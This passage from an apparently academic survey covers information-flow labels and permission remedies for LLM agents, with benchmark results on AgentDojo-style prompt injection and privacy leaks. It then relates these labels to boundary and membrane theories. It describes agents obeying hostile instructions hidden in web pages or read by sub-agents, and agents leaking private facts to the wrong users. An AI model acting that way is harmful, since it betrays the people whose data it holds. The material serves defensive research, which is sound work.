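CaMeL, another system from 2025, has one model turn the user's request into a program before that model sees any outside data. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that ordinary program analysis then applies to the agent's plan, which restores much of the visibility into the program that Jif has. CaMeL tags each value with where it came from and who may receive it. But the plan can't depend on what the agent finds, so a request to do today's tasks from a to-do list fails because the steps are in the list.

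The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a set of office tasks such as banking and messaging in which some of the content is written to misdirect the agent. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES stopped every attack in the set. With the label rules on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1.

Kolluri and colleagues later measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking a person to approve anything. With o3-mini, an agent that labeled its whole context finished 35.5%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own planner, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia builds on FIDES and also shows the model the labels and rules so that the model can plan around them.

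Fixing the whole plan in advance causes a larger drop in completed tasks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) takes this approach and also keeps labels on results that the agent stores for later requests. With the label rules on, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the lost tasks were legitimate ones that require acting on outside information, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

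*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets the agent decide what to do as it goes. In its system, Elba, the model writes short Haskell programs, and a type checker rejects any that would bypass the permitted operations. Elba uses the disjunction category labels of Stefan and colleagues, which an existing Haskell library enforces while the program runs. To keep its own label from becoming stricter, an agent can start a sub-agent that reads the restricted data and returns a sealed result, which the first agent can pass on unopened. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent can keep using any tools that its own label allows.

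Zhou and colleagues compared Elba with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks, using four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the range across the models when nobody was attacking:

| System | Tasks completed without label rules | Tasks completed with label rules |
|---|---|---|
| Elba | 14–18 | 8–10 |
| CaMeL | 13–17 | 4–6 |

All four models resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks in this comparison even without label rules, so those attacks are no longer a very useful test of the labels. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case, in which a sub-agent obeys whatever hostile text it reads. Between 15% and 42% of attacks then succeeded without the rules, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The rules reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

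AgentDojo mainly tests whether outsiders can take control of an agent. It does not test whether an agent that nobody has attacked will tell Bob something Alice meant only for Carla.

### Permission for what the label forbids

In the case of the three calendars, keeping data out of the planner's context only delays the problem, because somebody must eventually release a meeting time. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an agent can do after a label has blocked it. An APPA label specifies a set of permitted readers and a trust level. Before each tool call, the system works out the label the call would produce and refuses the call if any recipient is not among that label's permitted readers. It then gives the agent a list of available remedies.

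One remedy is a program that removes the sensitive details. Another is a child branch, which is a temporary copy of the agent. The child starts with its parent's label, reads the restricted file and returns an answer in a preset format. The parent's label changes only if the answer carries a stricter one. The third remedy is a ruling from an authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. A ruling covers one exact message to its exact recipients and leaves the label unchanged.

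Such a ruling is narrower than declassification in Myers and Liskov's model, where the relabeled copy stays available to its new readers. In Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues similarly ask people to approve single actions and offer no general declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate tasks they designed to exercise these remedies. APPA completed 88–90% of the runs, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. On AgentThreatBench, an outside set of 24 tasks, APPA completed 64–77% across models and prompts, with no successful attack in 720 runs. Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36–46% of Bench-Corp and let attacks through in 26–35% of the runs. This is weak evidence against FIDES, because the policies in those configurations did not express many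 of the rules that Bench-Corp checks.

The value of the remedies is clearer from tests that removed them. With one model, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the list of remedies. Attacks still failed, so the labels alone provided the security, but to complete many of its tasks the agent needed a way to continue after a refusal.

FlowSeal, the system described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), leaves most of these decisions to a separate model. It protects one person's records while an assistant that holds them deals with outsiders. It has separate labels for the sensitive records, the assistant's working memory and the outside world. Once the assistant has read a sensitive record, every message to an unfamiliar recipient goes to the separate model. That model sees the relevant records and the proposed message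 but not the conversation, so an outsider can't argue with it. It answers only "safe" or "blocked". If it blocks a message, the assistant can ask the person the records are about for consent.

Shim and colleagues replaced the separate model with two simpler rules to see how much it contributed. They measured leaks under an attack that disguises a request for information as ordinary teamwork, and usefulness on harmless requests:

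| Rule for unfamiliar recipients | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Block every message | 1.3% | 0% |
| Ask the separate model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Allow every message | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The difference between the first two leak rates reflects only a few runs. Blocking every message, the strictest form of the cautious fallback, made the assistant useless here, as in the calendar example. The people whose records could leak ignored all requests for consent in this test, so nothing could lift a block.

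Against three attacks of this general kind, FlowSeal leaked 0.5–2.3% of the private items, while an earlier defense that relied on instructions to the assistant leaked 44–76%. In a smaller trial with real email and document accounts, leakage was zero with FlowSeal and 34.7% with another defense.

Shim and colleagues also prove that no sensitive record can reach an outsider unless the separate model wrongly passes a message. That exception matters because the separate model decides every doubtful case. The 72.4% figure covers only tasks that required no private information. When a task did require it and the person was willing to consent, FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of the disclosures, compared with 61–86% under the other defenses, mainly because the assistant asked for consent less often. Such an assistant serves owners poorly when they want to share something.

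### Whose limits the label records

The agent systems differ in how close they come to Myers and Liskov's rule that each owner can relax only its own policy:

| System | Label | Who can permit a release that the label forbids |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | A trust level and one set of readers | The user, through a request that untrusted data has not influenced |
| CaMeL | The origin and permitted recipients of each value | Whoever writes the policy for each tool |
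| Elba | A formula that names principals | Programs that hold those principals' privileges |
| APPA | A trust level and one set of readers | Authorities that the deployer registers |
| FlowSeal | Three levels for one person's data | That person, or the separate model |

FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user is trustworthy and that threats come from outside. Kolluri and colleagues describe FIDES as letting an agent send data if every recipient is a permitted reader, or if the decision to send it arose in a trusted context. Suppose Bob shares a file with Alice alone, and Alice asks her agent to forward it to Dora. Alice's request is a trusted context, so the second condition can permit the transfer despite Bob's limit. These rules may suit a company that owns all the files and trusts its staff, but they do not protect Bob from Alice.

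APPA's rulings could in principle come from the owners themselves, since it allows several authorities to approve one call. Its label is the obstacle. When an agent reads several sources, APPA keeps only the readers common to all of them, and FIDES combines reader sets in the same way. For the three calendars this gives

{Alice, Bob} ∩ {Bob, Carla} ∩ {Carla, Alice} = ∅.

Suppose Alice now decides that anyone may see her calendar. In Myers and Liskov's model, her policy disappears from the agent's label, leaving {Bob: Bob, Carla; Carla: Carla, Alice}. Carla is on both remaining lists, so the agent can tell her when everyone is free.

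A system that stored only the empty set couldn't reach this answer, for the same reason that a shared reader list failed with the tax form. The set would also have been empty if Bob had listed only himself, and in that case Alice's change should have let nobody in. Because the system couldn't tell these cases apart, it would have to either ignore Alice's decision or risk overriding Bob's.

In one Bench-Corp task, an agent combines a personnel file and a finance file about a merger into a joint brief. The brief may go to the chief financial officer, who is a permitted reader of both files, but not to the controller. The combined label does not record which department excluded the controller, so the agent cannot tell from it whose permission would be enough to admit them. The agent could reread both files after one department had changed its list, but it would have to repeat all the work it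 had done since first reading them. Keeping a separate list for each owner, as Myers and Liskov do, would avoid this but make the label longer. APPA's remedies do not seem to depend on merging the lists.

Elba comes closest to the original model. After reading all three calendars, an agent could carry the formula Alice ∧ Bob ∧ Carla, and each owner's privilege would remove one name from it. But Zhou and colleagues tested it with only a single user, under policies that the developers wrote. FlowSeal's records are also more decentralized than its three levels. Each record names the person it concerns and its permitted recipients, and a summary of two records needs authorization for both. However, its formal model includes only one person to protect, so it does not cover disputes between two people.

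### When agents serve different people

Several experiments in 2026 studied agents that serve more than one person. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) contains 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares one system of agents, with no attacker and no conflict between the users. Each fact is marked with whether the task requires it and which users may have it. For example, an agent that schedules a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. Every task could be completed without leaking anything.

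Even with the best models, the agents did not reliably leave out inappropriate facts or keep information from users who should not have it. Giving each user a separate agent reduced these violations considerably, largely because the agents shared less of everything, but it also made them less useful. Adding a memory helped agents leave out inappropriate facts but led them to give more information to the wrong users. Agents were also more likely to pass on an inappropriate fact if it looked relevant to the task.

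Labels could prevent some of these leaks. A reader list can enforce the second mark but not the first, because a personnel officer may be entitled to know about the appointment and still have no need to see it in a meeting invitation. The statement "busy from 10 to 11 for a scan" also contains a useful fact and a private one, so somebody has to separate them before each can have its own label. Even then, people may disagree about the labels. Human reviewers agreed with 80.6% of the benchmark's marks on who may have a fact.

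Leaks can be worse among agents that serve the same person. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) tested networks where each user has separate agents for different areas of life. Without privacy instructions, agents that coordinated across these areas leaked two to three times as much as agents that dealt with other users. More capable models did the tasks better but also leaked more. Competing agents revealed much less about their own users. A label that names only Alice as owner and reader would not stop her medical agent from passing information to her work agent, since both act for her. She could create separate principals for the two parts of her life, as Myers suggested for private levels of secrecy, but she would have to do so before the agents began to communicate.

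Some joint decisions have to depend on private information. *WeClawArena* (2026), a test of agents that work for different users, includes a trading team whose members vote on investments without exposing their portfolios or strategy notes in the shared discussion. A sensible vote depends on the portfolio, so the cautious fallback would forbid agents to vote. For agents to vote, each member would have to permit the release of the vote and nothing else, much as owners permit a single expression in the scheme of Magazinius and colleagues. But nobody can check how a language model arrived at its vote. Restricting votes to yes or no would at least limit each one to one bit about the portfolio, although a long series could reveal much more.

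## Whether labels describe agents that control their own membranes

A trading agent that votes but keeps its portfolio private controls what crosses its own membrane. The decentralized label model seems like a natural way to describe many such agents, because each owner controls only its own policies. No published work seems to have matched owner-controlled labels to agent membranes, so the match is an inference from two literatures that developed separately. How well the two match depends on what Critch means by a boundary.

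### Critch's definition

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch treats the world as a sequence of states, each of which depends on the past only through the state just before it. The complete state of the world at any moment divides into four parts:

| Symbol | Part | In a person, for example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Viscera: the inside of the system | Thoughts |
| A | Active boundary: features that the viscera mainly control | Speech and movement |
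| P | Passive boundary: features that the environment mainly controls | What reaches the eyes and ears |
| E | Environment: everything else | Other people |

In a perfect boundary, influence passes out only through A and in only through P. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others like this a Markov blanket. Once you know the values of those variables, you can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket", approximate because real boundaries leak and directed because influence passes in and out through separate channels. In a living system, the boundary and viscera must also make decisions that keep the arrangement going.

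Critch measures the leaks with two formulas, in which a prime marks the next moment in time:

Infil(φ) = Agg Mut(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfil(φ) = Agg Mut(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

φ is a probability distribution over histories of the world. Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the values from all moments, for example by taking their average or maximum.

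Suppose Alice's agent holds a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the hum of its processor lets an eavesdropper guess the bit with 90% accuracy. The exfiltration at that moment is about 0.53 bits. If the processor hums only once in 100 moments, the maximum exfiltration is still 0.53 bits, but the average is about 0.005 bits. For a password, the maximum is the better guide because one leak is enough to compromise it.

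Critch describes a system by a decision rule, which takes V, A and P and gives the probabilities of the next V and A. The rule doesn't depend on E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A system with zero infiltration still responds to the world, but only through what it perceives.

### Leaks through the agent's own actions

Suppose Alice's agent emails the secret bit to a stranger. The email is part of A, and someone who knows A learns nothing more about the bit from what the stranger does next, so exfiltration is zero. Under a label system, this would be a leak unless Alice had permitted it.

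The two ideas fit together once they are given separate jobs. Let O stand for P and E together. The rules of mutual information then give

Mut(O′; V | O) ≤ Mut(A; V | O) + Mut(O′; V | A, O).

The left side is what the outside learns about the agent's inside in one step. The first term on the right is what the agent's actions reveal, and a reader policy limits who may receive that. The second term is the exfiltration at that step, which includes leaks through timing or power consumption. Under Jif's rules, preventing those leaks is largely left to the machine that runs the program. A reader policy therefore assumes that the membrane works, and governs what passes through its gate.

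*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, combines both parts in a small design. One agent can read a project's private source code but has no network access. A second agent can search for research papers but has no access to the project, and the two communicate only by mail. If S is the source code, M is everything the first agent mails and E is everything the second sends out, the design aims for the chain

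S → M → E,

given the public information. The second agent's traffic can then depend on the source code only through the mail. If the first agent sends only the paper's sample question, "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", its 49 characters can carry at most 392 bits about the code, however many pages the second agent downloads. The bound assumes that nothing else about the mail, such as its timing, carries information. A Markov blanket alone would not give that figure, because it limits where information can pass but not how much.

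Critch's measure of infiltration has the same limitation. If a web page contains a hidden instruction and the agent obeys it, infiltration is zero because the instruction came in through P. Viruses that enter a cell through its own receptors pose the same problem. An integrity label would record that a stranger had influenced the text, and a rule could stop the agent from using that text to choose a payment.

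### Authority over one's own boundary

Later writers emphasize control more. In *Agent membranes and causal distance* (2024), Chris Lakin, who also writes as Chipmonk, describes a bacterium that controls what enters and leaves through channels in its membrane. Lakin compares this with a computer system that verifies the information it receives and signs the information it sends. Such a membrane gives an agent "causal distance", which protects it from threats it would otherwise need physical distance to avoid. In *What is autonomy?* (2024), Lakin defines autonomy as not having your insides controlled by your outsides, and concedes that complete autonomy is impossible.

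Labels offer Bob a similar benefit when he lets WebTax use his income figures.

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant (2022) comes even closer to the language of computer security. Keeping information inside a boundary maintains privacy, which corresponds to confidentiality, and stopping outside features from controlling the inside maintains free will, which corresponds to integrity. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) likens an agent's unique ability to observe its own experience to a read privilege, and its unique ability to control its actions to a write privilege. It connects these ideas to computer scientist Mark Miller's object-capability model, in which a program can use only the resources it holds a reference to. This is the nearest precedent for comparing boundaries with labels, but capabilities determine who may use a resource, while labels also restrict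 what happens to the information afterwards.

### Matching the parts

With the gate and the wall kept separate, the label model maps onto membranes as follows:

| Label model | Agent with a membrane |
|---|---|
| Principal | Agent |
| Reader policy | A limit on what the agent's actions may reveal, and to whom |
| Writer policy on the agent's own variables | A limit on whose influence the agent accepts |
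| Declassification | The agent opens its membrane outwards |
| Endorsement, or adding an integrity guarantee | The agent opens its membrane inwards |

The first row works better from right to left, because every agent can have a principal, but a role such as "manager" is a principal with no interior of its own. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) explicitly separates principals from agents in groups of language-model agents. Its principals are independent credential holders and need not match the agents one to one. An agent may relay a reimbursement approval without being entitled to sign it or trigger the payment. For each protected action, the system lists the sets of principals whose joint signatures are enough to authorize it. The agents' membranes would not show which agents could authorize the payment.

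Critch's definition is not detailed enough for reader policies, because E lumps all outsiders together. To express {Alice: Alice, Bob}, the model must split E into Bob and everyone else. One commenter on Critch's essay sketched how two agents would communicate by connecting each one's active boundary to the other's passive boundary. A reader policy would then specify which of these connections may carry a given piece of data.

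Under a writer policy, a guarantee on a message describes the message's history. It blocks untrusted data only when Alice's agent requires that guarantee for data stored in one of its own variables. The agent can still read a stranger's message, but it must store the text in a less trusted variable.

Labels have most to offer in the last two rows, because the boundary literature lacks a formal account of consent. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, the AI safety researcher known as davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a surgeon cut out a tumour. A machine built to defend people's boundaries might stop the operation. Preventing this requires what davidad calls boundary protocols. Critch hopes to develop them, but davidad does not yet see the mathematics for them.

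In the label model, the patient could endorse one influence from one surgeon and keep every other restriction. The later work on robustness would also require that the surgeon had not influenced the decision. That is too strict as it stands, because a patient's consent should depend on what the surgeon says about the tumour. The patient would first have to accept the advice as trustworthy, as with the customer who chooses which file to download. Labels can represent that step, but they can't be used to distinguish good advice from manipulation.

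The mapping is most convincing where no agent has authority over the rest. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents, calls a system multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent and no principal has authority over the others' agents. Resolving conflicts between them requires mutual agreement, an arbitration policy agreed in advance or an arbiter they all accept. Labels let the agents work together before they resolve these conflicts, because every owner's policy applies until then. Alice can consent to a release only for herself, just as one paramecium can open its membrane without opening the other's.

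Both approaches are better at forbidding harm than at requiring help. A commenter on Lakin's compilation imagines an AI that runs the whole economy until people can no longer support themselves, then stops. The AI would have crossed nobody's boundary, and no label's reader list would make it keep working. Davidad accepts that protecting boundaries is not enough for safety and that things such as clean air and water would need separate rules.

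### After the data has left

Suppose Alice sends Carla a file labeled {Alice: Alice, Carla}. The label lets Carla read the file but still forbids her to pass it to Dora. A membrane acts only at the boundary between an agent and the world, so once the file is in Carla's memory, it is part of her viscera and Alice's membrane can no longer control it.

To enforce Alice's policy there, a mechanism has to track what happens inside Carla's agent. Jif does this by examining a program's whole text. In the dialogue with davidad, Lakin observes that other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you could scan a person's brain in detail and simulate it, the idea of a boundary would break down. A platform that tracks labels inside Carla's agent comes uncomfortably close to having that kind of access.

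Carla's agent could refuse the inspection. The platform could then control only the agent's inputs and outputs, and would be left with the cautious fallback that makes language-model agents so hard to use. Precise labels therefore conflict with closed membranes, which is the most serious difficulty for the mapping. Carla can resolve the conflict by letting a checker she trusts inspect her agent, but she then relies on something outside her own membrane.

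Carla's agreement also makes a moral difference. If the platform attaches Alice's label without Carla's permission, it restricts Carla's actions from the inside. If Carla accepts the label as a condition of receiving the file, the restriction is closer to a promise. A reply below the compilation tentatively suggests that someone who makes a promise gives the other party a piece of herself, so breaking the promise violates the other party's membrane. This seems a strained account of boundaries, but it explains why a restriction on Carla could belong to Alice.

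Alice could instead keep the file on her own machine and use what programmers call a "membrane" to control access to it. *What is a membrane?* (ezyang, 2013) explains that a program cannot just give another machine an object's memory address, because the address is meaningless there. It supplies a wrapper, which stands for the object and contains what is needed to reach it. If Carla's agent holds only a wrapper, each request has to come back to Alice's side, where she can refuse it. But the membrane protects only information she has not yet released. If Carla asks for the total on an invoice and receives it, she can copy it.

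### Finding an owner in causal structure

Ownership is a starting assumption of the label model, so whoever first labels an item has great power over it. Critch's approach might supply a more neutral starting point. Critch conjectures that respect for boundaries tends to emerge among living systems because causation and mutual information mean the same thing to all of them, whatever they want. Mutually distrusting parties could then agree on each other's boundaries without agreeing on anyone's preferences. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to prove.

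Agreement would be harder than this suggests, because both measures depend on φ. If the environment never changes, infiltration is zero for every system, even one that would collapse at the first attack. Similarly, a hidden trigger that exposes Alice's bit once in a million runs adds only about a millionth of a bit to the expected exfiltration. Noninterference, by contrast, fails if even one sequence of commands leaks the bit. Parties who fear each other need a guarantee of that kind, or at least a φ that gives substantial weight to deliberate attacks, and they may disagree about which attacks to include.

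Some boundaries also seem to depend on choice. *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* distinguishes a boundary that something actively maintains, such as a bacterium's membrane, from a line that someone draws on a map. Ownership of data often looks more like the line on the map. A commenter on the dialogue with davidad points out that property rights and community borders start from local law and custom, which vary widely. The commenter raises similar questions about bodily boundaries, such as how much alcohol one person may feed another before it counts as a violation, and whether euthanasia is always a violation.

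Critch's formulas clearly count no exfiltration from Bob when Alice passes on a fact about him. Suppose Bob has told Alice his diagnosis, and she tells Dora. From Bob's point of view, Alice is part of E. Exfiltration measures only what the next state of the world reveals to someone who already knows the present E, including everything in Alice's head, so her disclosure adds nothing to it. The same is true if Bob never told her and she publishes her own bit, which happens to match his. Critch's measure counts information as outside once anyone outside has it, but Bob cares a great deal whether only Alice has it or everyone does.

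Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, define secrecy between particular agents instead. Let K_i(x) be the set of situations that agent i cannot tell apart from situation x. Agent j maintains total secrecy from i if

K_i(x) ∩ K_j(y) ≠ ∅ for all situations x and y.

Total secrecy means that whatever i sees, every state of j remains possible. The definition can also protect just one part of j's state, such as a diagnosis. How i learns something does not matter, so Alice's disclosure breaks Bob's secrecy from Dora. The correlated bits show why Halpern and O'Neill also give a probabilistic version. Alice's bit leaves both values of Bob's bit possible, so total secrecy holds, but the probabilistic version fails because the observer now thinks one value is more likely than before.

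A definition of secrecy can be used to show that Bob has lost something, but not that Alice wronged him. To show that she did, someone must decide whether Bob may control what she says. The same problem arises in reverse if Bob remembers that Alice was ill and she wants to own a policy on his account of it. In the discussion below *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone*, one commenter warns against letting people draw their boundaries wherever they like, because someone could then draw a boundary around you and shoot anyone who tried to talk to you. The commenter insists that nobody naturally has sovereignty over another person or over whom that person talks to.

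This objection seems decisive against giving Alice a policy on everything Bob says about her, because that policy would put his speech inside her boundary. The objection is much weaker against a label on a file that she lent him on terms he accepted. Information that two people have told each other, as in Maya and Leo's conversation, is an intermediate case, in which neither person's membrane contains all of it.

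Garrabrant's treatment of "thick" boundaries describes such shared information better. In this version, the boundary is the overlap between the inside and the outside. Suppose that Alice knows two bits, a and c, and Bob knows b and c. Each has four possible states, but only eight of the 16 combinations are possible because they must agree on c. Once c is fixed, a and b can vary independently. The shared bit belongs to both agents, much like jointly owned data. The mathematics doesn't specify whether one of them may release it alone.

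### Firms, members and overlapping agents

A firm also has an inside and an outside, and its employees are agents with boundaries of their own. In the discussion of *What is inside an agent's membrane?*, one commenter says that agents can sit within several nested membranes, so anyone dealing with them needs to know which membrane they are dealing with. A reply adds that a citizen is inside a country, but a membrane still mediates between the two.

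The acts-for relation does not capture this arrangement. If Acme acts for Bob because he is inside the firm, it can release his medical records, and if Bob acts for Acme because he works there, he can release all of its secrets. The owned principal Acme:Bob comes closer, because it leaves Bob's private affairs to the separate principal Bob. A formula can then require two directors to sign before Acme releases anything, so one member cannot open the firm's boundary alone.

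Critch's measures work less well for a disloyal employee. Suppose Bob emails Rival to say whether Acme will bid for a contract. Exfiltration across Bob's own boundary is zero, because the information left through his action. If Acme's active boundary consists only of its official announcements, exfiltration from Acme is one bit, assuming a bid and no bid were equally likely. But Critch assigns a feature to the active boundary if the viscera mainly control it, and Bob is part of Acme's viscera. His email then counts as Acme's action, and exfiltration is again zero. Causal structure alone cannot distinguish this betrayal from ordinary business correspondence. That requires knowing who had authority to send the message, which a label records.

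Garrabrant raised a related doubt in the comments on Critch's essay. Both sides, or neither, may seem to control some parts of a boundary, so dividing it cleanly into active and passive parts might not be natural. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to determine which side controls each feature more. That would settle the classification, but a firm that shares a document with a supplier needs to know who may publish it, and having 60% of the causal credit does not obviously give either of them that right.

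Boundaries can overlap without one agent containing the other. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that the mind's boundary is nested and can sometimes include objects around a person. If Bob relies on notes he keeps on Acme's server, the notes might fall within both his boundary and the firm's. Labels handle this easily, because {Bob: Bob, Acme; Acme: Acme, Bob} names both as owners and doesn't have to assign the notes to only one of them.

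### Agents that move or have copies

Abram Demski, who credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat, objected in 2023 that Markov blankets could not represent agents' boundaries at all. In a model with one variable for each small region of space at each moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables. The set must be chosen without knowing whether a grasshopper will hop left or right, which depends on what the grasshopper sees. If the set surrounds both possible landing places, it also encloses a lot of space outside the grasshopper, and if it surrounds only one, the grasshopper may land outside it.

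Demski withdrew the objection after commenters pointed out that a blanket need not be a fixed set of places. It can use variables such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. The title of his essay, as listed in Chipmonk (2023), *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, now makes an exception for "non-causal" blankets. Such variables may not fit neatly into a causal model, which would be a problem for Critch, who needs causal directions to tell actions from perceptions. Defining them also requires some way of picking out the grasshopper, which was part of what the boundary was meant to provide.

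The label model avoids this problem by identifying principals by name. If Alice's agent moves to another machine, it still acts for the principal Alice, and her data keeps its labels as long as the new machine enforces them. Two copies of her agent can also run at once with her authority. Critch discusses copies under functional decision theory, in which an agent regards every part of the world that runs its function as itself. Critch notes that this leaves a similar difficulty, since nearly identical programs still have to decide whether they are the same. In a label system, Alice decides by granting or withholding her authority. If one copy later picks up a hostile instruction and starts acting on it, that copy can still release all her data until she revokes its authority.
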